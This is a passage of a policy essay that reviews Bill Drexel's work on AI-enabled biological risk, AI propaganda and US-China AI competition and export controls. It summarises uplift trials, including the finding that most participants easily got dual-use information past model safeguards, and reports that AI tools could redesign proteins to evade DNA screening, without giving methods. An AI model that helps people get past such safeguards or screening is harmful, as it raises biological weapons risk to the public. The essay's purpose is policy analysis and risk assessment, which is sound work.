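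- Make government spending on biodefense more flexible, so that it can respond to unfamiliar threats.
- In the long term, consider licensing a narrow set of biological design tools if potentially catastrophic capabilities begin to appear.

Screening comes first because an AI model can produce only information, which an attacker still has to turn into biological material. A company that makes DNA can check the sequence and the customer before it ships an order, regardless of which AI model the customer used.

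Biological design tools are specialized AI models that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material. Scientists use them for drug and vaccine research, so a broad licensing rule would burden much useful work. The conditional wording limits that burden, but it works only if someone notices when a tool has become dangerous. The recommendation on regular testing covers only foundation models. Cicero and her colleagues proposed evaluations for models trained on large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data, and these evaluations would fill that gap.

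Drexel and Withers argue that heavy investment in AI for biotechnology may reward speed over safety, and that this danger is particularly acute in China, where other features of the biotechnology sector further raise the risk of serious accidents. Drexel had been blunter in May 2024, when he told Heath (2024) for *Don't fear AI-driven "biosurveillance," experts say* that "all of the most severe risks" from man-made biological agents were related to China. He cited the country's history of state-led attempts to leapfrog foreign technology "that end in tragedy", the same argument the 2023 essay makes about challengers in a race.

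The word "all" is hard to reconcile with the report that followed. The report's most pressing AI-related concern is a nonstate attacker, who could be in any country. The case against China is about laboratory accidents. Haste and heavy spending are reasons to worry about accidents, but they can't replace a comparison of accident rates.

### Uplift trials in 2025 and 2026

Later trials used stronger models, and one took place in a real laboratory. Their results differ sharply depending on whether participants worked at a computer or in the laboratory.

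Chatbots made a large difference to computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology on eight sets of difficult problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets where the two groups could be compared, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only 57 people took part, and 10 of them did all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

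The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, which suggests that people had not yet learned to get the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the safeguards.

The laboratory trial had a much less dramatic result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks of laboratory work in summer 2025. Participants worked alone on tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety filters switched off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without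 it (6.6%).

Because only nine people finished, the trial could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

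This appears to support those who regard practical skill as the main barrier, but a reanalysis makes that conclusion less secure. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio examined the advice the models had given participants. They found that the 2025 models were frequently wrong, so some participants may have failed because of bad instructions rather than a lack of practical skill. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which removes one reason for the weak result in 2025 but will not necessarily lead to more completed experiments.

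Two RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey, had already challenged the emphasis on practical skill. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) argues that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can acquire difficult skills, although evidence from chemistry applies only imperfectly to work with living material.

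Newer evidence on planning is less consistent with RAND's 2024 result. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, a July 2026 update to an earlier plan, cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model, but it gives no figures. Zhang and colleagues report that similar trials at Anthropic contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

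None of these trials measures the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The pooled estimate from 2025 was far below fivefold. The measured effect of mid-2025 models on laboratory work is therefore still "marginal", but the help AI gives a novice at a computer no longer is.

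### How far the four capabilities have moved

Experimental instructions have improved the most. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (October 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found stronger performance on biology questions, although the models still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish. Real misuse may involve people with more training than the novices in most trials. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

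Automation has advanced further in software than in laboratories. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can increasingly run biological design tools on their own. These agents give people without specialist training access to some of the tools' capabilities, and they let experts test far more designs than before. In early examples, AI has planned experiments and humans have carried them out. GovAI treats wider automation of the physical work as a future possibility.

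Progress on designing biological material has been uneven. Biological design tools can now design new proteins, predict how genetic changes will affect an organism and help engineer molecules that never existed in nature, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) calls protein design a relatively simple biological problem and finds that using AI to create new self-replicating agents, such as viruses, is challenging at every phase from design to testing. Better protein design is therefore only indirect evidence of progress toward precision engineering of viruses. The AI agents that GovAI describes, however, complicate Drexel and Withers's advice, which recommends testing for foundation models and licensing for biological design tools. A foundation model that can run a design tool by itself falls partly into both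 categories.

Genetic susceptibility is the capability with the least evidence of change. The uplift trials did not measure it, and a weapon aimed at a particular population remains as speculative as it was in 2024.

### What became policy

Gene-synthesis screening has come closest to adoption, although the main federal step was already under way when Drexel and Withers published. Axios reported that month that, starting in October 2024, federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from companies that screen purchases. Harvard's Belfer Center says US frameworks have improved screening for federally funded research but do not bind all private suppliers. A malicious customer can therefore look for a company with weaker checks. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others published an open letter supporting mandatory screening and recordkeeping.

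AI has made screening harder. Companies traditionally compare orders with databases of known dangerous sequences. In late 2025, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, researchers showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs failed to recognize them. Making today's screening mandatory would hold careless suppliers to the same standard as careful ones, but the software would need regular updates to keep up with new design tools.

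Federal requirements for testing foundation models are weaker than they were when the report came out. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to test their most advanced models for biological dangers and report the results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, which CSIS quotes in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, acknowledges that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors" to make harmful pathogens. Yet in July 2026 the commission found that no federal framework required developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model.

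The commission wants secure facilities for testing leading models, openly available models and specialized biological models before deployment. That would extend testing to the design tools that Drexel and Withers left out of their second recommendation. The commission does not propose licensing, and it warns that guardrails alone cannot solve the problem. The 2024 report's advice on cloud-based guardrails can do little about open models such as Moonshot's, which people can run without the developer's oversight.

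## Computing power, authoritarian control and rivalry with China

Before they wrote about biology, Drexel and Withers had objected to openly released AI models for a political reason. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, they argued in an article for The Hill, *Generative AI Could Be an Authoritarian Breakthrough in Brainwashing* (2023), that such systems would do the most harm inside dictatorships. Over the next two years, Drexel developed a broader strategy for AI competition with China, and he revised part of it in 2026.

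### Chatbots and propaganda

Western debate in early 2023 was mostly about Russian and Chinese disinformation aimed at Americans. Drexel and Withers pointed out that people in open societies see only a small fraction of the propaganda that the Russian and Chinese governments direct at their own citizens.

Before language models, a propaganda office could repeat one slogan to everyone or pay writers to compose different messages for farmers, students and soldiers. A language model can write a fluent new message for each group at almost no cost. As in targeted advertising, the office can then send each version to the people most likely to believe it, measure their reactions, and have the model write more of what worked. Independent technologists in democracies work against online manipulation, whereas an autocrat can put the whole state behind it. Drexel and Withers add that many Chinese and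 Russian agencies, with multibillion-dollar budgets, already compete to build propaganda tools. In 2019 Xi Jinping told his party to use AI to "comprehensively increase" its ability to mold public opinion.

Chatbots could also aid censorship, which the article says little about. When a censor removes pages from a search engine, users may notice that something is missing. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so if its developer trains it on the official version of events, users may have no sign that anything was left out.

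Research supports the claim that AI can write persuasive propaganda. An experiment described in a brief from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could do so. The researchers compared its articles with propaganda written by people, discarding machine-written articles that were much longer or shorter than the human ones. Newer models are even more persuasive, but greater persuasiveness often comes with less accuracy, according to two studies described in Butler Eagle's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion*.

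Persuading a whole population is harder. *Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight First Amendment Institute review of the 2024 elections, concludes that people had exaggerated AI's effect on those elections. Propagandists struggle to reach the right audience, tailored political messages have limited effect, and people's circumstances shape their votes more than AI-generated content does. A government that controls the media can reach its audience more easily, so the first limit may not apply in China, but the other two may. People who distrust state television also have no obvious reason to trust a state chatbot.

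Drexel and Withers wanted American companies to stop publishing the technical details of their most advanced models, and the US government to restrict exports of those models to untrustworthy partners. They reasoned that models cost enormous sums to build but very little to copy, so one theft or open release would be enough for a model to spread. Their advice assumed that the best models available to autocrats would be American. By September 2026, Chinese open-weight models were "growing in popularity around the world", according to Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology program at CNAS. Keeping American models closed no longer prevents the Chinese government from having a capable chatbot.

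### Chips and treaties in 2023

Chips are easier to control than AI models, which can be sent as files. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make and customs officers can intercept. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. When Joe Webster asked for policy advice in 2023, Drexel called the restrictions a step toward keeping "the most dangerous possible capabilities" from China, though he warned that nothing was foolproof.

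Drexel was less hopeful about treaties. In June 2023, OpenAI's leaders and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, were promoting a global AI body modeled on nuclear arms control. Drexel and Michael Depp replied in *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (Foreign Policy, 2023) that creating such a body fast enough to keep up with AI was "likely a pipe dream", given the history of nuclear controls.

In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson answered them and other skeptics that summer. They conceded that the Soviet Union vetoed the first American plan for international control and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came more than a decade after Hiroshima. But they considered the agency one of the most effective international bodies, because it combines political independence with the technical skill to inspect public and private sites. They also rejected the idea that AI is too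 intangible to inspect, since it runs on chips in buildings that use a lot of power.

Their defense shows that such an agency can work once it exists, but not that governments could set one up in time, which is what Drexel and Depp doubted.

### *Promethean Rivalry*

Drexel set out a full strategy in *Promethean Rivalry*, a CNAS report published in April 2025. The title refers to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Drexel groups AI with nuclear energy and spaceflight, technologies that changed the basic conditions of human life, and argues that rivalry over such technologies is partly about prestige and moral leadership. The moon landing impressed the world even though it gave the United States no direct military or economic benefit.

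He rates four fields on how much influence the United States and China have over their development and how likely the two countries are to cooperate.

| Field | Examples of what is at stake | US and Chinese influence | Prospects for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict norms | Autonomous weapons, human judgment in war | Medium | Low |
| State power | Surveillance, censorship, predictive policing | High | Negligible |
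| Emerging bioethics | Human genetic engineering, reproductive selection | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risks | AI in biosecurity, cybersecurity and nuclear systems; loss of control | Medium | Medium-low |

The United States and China have only medium influence over the norms of war because less advanced countries can easily adapt AI tools for the battlefield. Drexel thinks the United States is losing the contest over norms for state power. The Chinese government is by far the largest customer for techno-authoritarian tools, digital systems for surveillance, censorship and political control, and its orders largely determine what companies develop. Chinese firms then sell these tools abroad. Democracies have no comparable buyer and no clear idea of what tools they would buy.

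Catastrophic risk has the best rating for cooperation, but Drexel doubts that agreements would achieve much. He considers China's poor safety culture the greatest source of danger, and suggests that spreading American AI in place of Chinese AI may do more good than a limited treaty. His suggestion depends on American AI being safer in practice, which is harder to assume after the American security-test failures of 2026.

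His case for "decisive technical superiority" follows from the low ratings. He argues that the problems call for cooperation, but that China will not cooperate. If the two countries have nearly equal AI capabilities, each will loosen its standards to get ahead. He concludes that the United States needs a large lead. "Even near-equal AI capabilities between the superpowers become hazardous," Drexel said when CNAS released the report.

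This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 essay's claim that a challenger takes more risks than an incumbent. If that claim is right, a wider American lead would tempt China to take more risks, at least until the gap became too wide to be worth trying to close. Drexel might answer that a country with a comfortable lead can be careful and can set the standards that other countries adopt. But the accidents he fears most would happen in Chinese laboratories, and American caution would not prevent them.

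The report also advises American officials to talk less about AI's risks when dealing with other countries. Many developing countries suspect that safety rules are meant to keep the technology from them, and China encourages this suspicion. Some countries without nuclear weapons felt the same way about nuclear controls. Drexel wants Washington to promote AI's benefits and pursue safety diplomacy more discreetly.

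Changing the message has not been enough, and talk of an American victory may put developing countries off as much as talk of extinction does. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration spoke of winning. At a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *American AI in a Changing World*, a speaker said this "position of dominance" had let Beijing present itself as the inclusive alternative. The panel also heard that developing countries do not want to be pawns in a contest between great powers.

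To compete on state power, Drexel proposes that the United States and its partners create a techno-democracy innovation fund equal to 15% of China's estimated annual spending on technology for authoritarian control. He also wants a President's Council on Artificial Intelligence to work out how AI could strengthen democracy. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, praised the report in the Washington Examiner's *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*. He agreed that only a clear American lead would be safe, but preferred existing agencies to new ethics bodies.

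In July 2025 Drexel applied the same reasoning to domestic law, arguing in Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy* that two American court rulings on AI and copyright would have enormous implications for the competition with China.

### *Three Models* and what changed

By June 2026 Drexel had grown doubtful about decisive superiority. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) describes three unstated assumptions that people in Washington tend to make about how the rivalry will determine the moral character of AI.

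Under "breakaway tech dominance", the country that masters AI first becomes so powerful that its values spread with its influence. Drexel's precedents are the Assyrians' mastery of iron and Britain's industrial revolution, which carried British law and language around the world. His counterexample is the atomic bomb. Many of its developers expected it to give the United States a lasting advantage, but that advantage ended after four years.

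Drexel now thinks neither country is likely to gain and keep a dominant lead in AI. Chinese laboratories trail American ones by only months while spending a fraction as much, and he says even many optimistic researchers have become skeptical of a "takeoff", in which an AI system improves itself faster than people could. If a takeoff happened, a lead of a few months might be decisive, so the narrow gap is reassuring only if the skeptics are right.

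"Encoded values" are moral choices built into a technology. Roman engineers sent water to public fountains first, then to public baths, and only later to private homes. The internet's designers made it decentralized and hard to control. Developers can encode values more directly in AI by training a model to express them, and Chinese regulations require leading systems to "uphold core socialist values". American developers pay more attention to ethics, Drexel says, but much of it is for show, and some of their products may weaken democracy through deepfakes and by amplifying extreme content.

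The internet is a strange example for this model, because China turned a technology designed for freedom into a tool for surveillance and censorship. Drexel concludes that values do not survive without effort. One could also conclude that who owns a technology matters more than who designed it. If so, exporting democratic AI might achieve little in a country whose government wants something else. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, writes that technologies are seldom authoritarian in themselves, and gives American examples of worrying uses, including tools to identify people for deportation.

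Still, Chilukuri at CNAS says Chinese models are spreading as free, customizable alternatives to closed American ones. This fits Drexel's prediction that cheap Chinese AI could outcompete slightly better American products.

"Emergent control regimes" are rules and institutions that rivals develop over time because each finds them useful. In 1945 nobody could have predicted the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA. Drexel stresses that the United States also gained an advantage from nuclear diplomacy. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech made America look generous and drew the Soviet Union into expensive reactor projects abroad. Later treaties limited the number of weapons while leaving the United States free to improve the quality of its own.

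Backovsky and Bryson had used the same speech to argue against Drexel's side in 2023. Drexel still does not fully agree with them. The objection in 2023 was that no institution would be in place in time, and he still dismisses most current proposals as naive. But he now calls control regimes for autonomous weapons and human gene editing "not far-fetched", though a year earlier he had rated the prospects for cooperation in both fields as low.

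Others think he concedes too much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that US courts would hold the United States to an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that China did not comply. It adds that China, being behind, gains by slowing everyone else down. Drexel also stressed verification in 2023, but his 2026 essay mentions it only in its account of nuclear history and does not explain how inspectors would check a model or a gene-editing program. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear comparison altogether.

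Drexel still supports much of the 2025 program. He wants a national council on AI and democracy, now modeled on President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. He also wants to stop American companies from helping build China's surveillance state, and to work with partners such as India on affordable AI for developing countries. The earlier report also recommended a political declaration on AI in biotechnology and continued diplomacy on norms for military AI. The main change is in what he expects a technical lead to achieve.

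### The case against racing

In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel anticipated the objection that a race for supremacy would make developers careless. He replied that the competition was "unavoidably already underway" and that no better alternative was feasible.

This is a fair answer to anyone hoping to prevent a race, but many critics accept that the two countries are competing and want strict safety standards anyway. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that the United States set limits on acceptable risk during the nuclear arms race while staying ahead of the Soviet Union. It lists the 2023 essay by Drexel and Kelley among works that use an AI arms race to justify abandoning such limits. That is unfair, because Drexel and Kelley called in the essay for American companies and the government to do more about safety.

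"Unavoidably" also leaves out how Washington came to think of AI as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* emphasizes the influence of a 2021 national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and filled with industry insiders. The commission warned about China's progress and recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The insiders' financial interest is a reason to check the warning but does not make it false. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, a 2026 article in Just Security, likens such warnings to the claim around 1960 that the Soviets led in missiles, which turned out to be false. The comparison is apt for claims that China is about to overtake the United States, but less apt for Drexel's more modest claim that China is close behind.

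Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Kevin Frazier made a different criticism in *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025). They argued that governments are measuring the wrong thing, because the greatest benefits will go to countries that use AI widely, and not necessarily to the one that builds the best model first. Drexel's 2026 essay comes close to this position.

### The 2026 dispute over chips

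Drexel's advice on compute has been brief. He backed chip restrictions in 2023, called for a larger American lead in computing capacity in 2025, and left chips out of the 2026 essay, which appeared during a political fight over chips.

In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow exports of certain advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Sam Bresnick, in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), attributes the administration's softer line to alarm over Chinese controls on rare earth exports. In January, a House committee advanced the AI Overwatch Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, the bill would give Congress 30 days to review and possibly block each export license, and would ban sales of chips more powerful than the H200. The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look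 for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* that Congress was still considering tighter controls in early December.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defended looser controls on the mistaken ground that AI progress had reached a plateau. By June the Trump administration was restricting foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. CSIS's *Export Controls* makes a stronger argument for loosening them, that the controls have pushed China to speed up its efforts to make its own chips. The controls also strain alliances. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says Washington dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the policy and that both still resist parts of it.

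Drexel's colleagues at Hudson disagree about chip controls. In *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, Hsu calls the H200 decision sensible because withholding individual chips matters less than it did, though he still favors targeted controls. In *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute*, Sobolik wants to withhold high-end chips and says China has already used American ones for military training.

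CSIS reports that Nvidia expects no meaningful H200 shipments in the near term because the American and Chinese governments have both imposed restrictions. The 2026 decision is therefore a poor test of what happens when American controls loosen.

Chinese companies have also been able to rent access to advanced chips that they could not buy. A laboratory can train a model in a foreign data center, which, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* explains, provides advanced computing power without moving any hardware across a border. Earlier controls on shipments left this route open. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. It is too early to tell how much the rule will slow Chinese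 developers.

In June 2026 the US government imposed a restriction similar to, but much broader than, the limits on model exports that Drexel and Withers proposed in 2023. It told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, then lifted the restriction on July 1. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that this undermined the administration's own effort to spread American AI. Drexel's strategy has the same tension, because he wants American systems to be both closely guarded and widely used. His 2023 wording would have reduced the conflict by restricting only untrustworthy partners, while the government's ban made it worse by including allies.

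So far, export controls have not produced the decisive lead that Drexel wanted in 2025. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and supports the controls, says democracies have a substantial lead in compute. The lead in models is smaller. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, some assessments put China's open models three to six months behind the best American systems, and Epoch AI, a research group, puts the gap closer to seven months. The gap stays narrow partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

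A steady American lead is not enough to keep dangerous capabilities out of China, which was the purpose Drexel gave for the controls in 2023. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* said that even if China stays six to nine months behind, its models will become a concern once they pass certain thresholds of absolute capability. If an American model became able to help with a biological attack in January, a Chinese model that anyone could download might match it by autumn. The controls would have given governments those months to prepare, for instance by making gene-synthesis screening mandatory.
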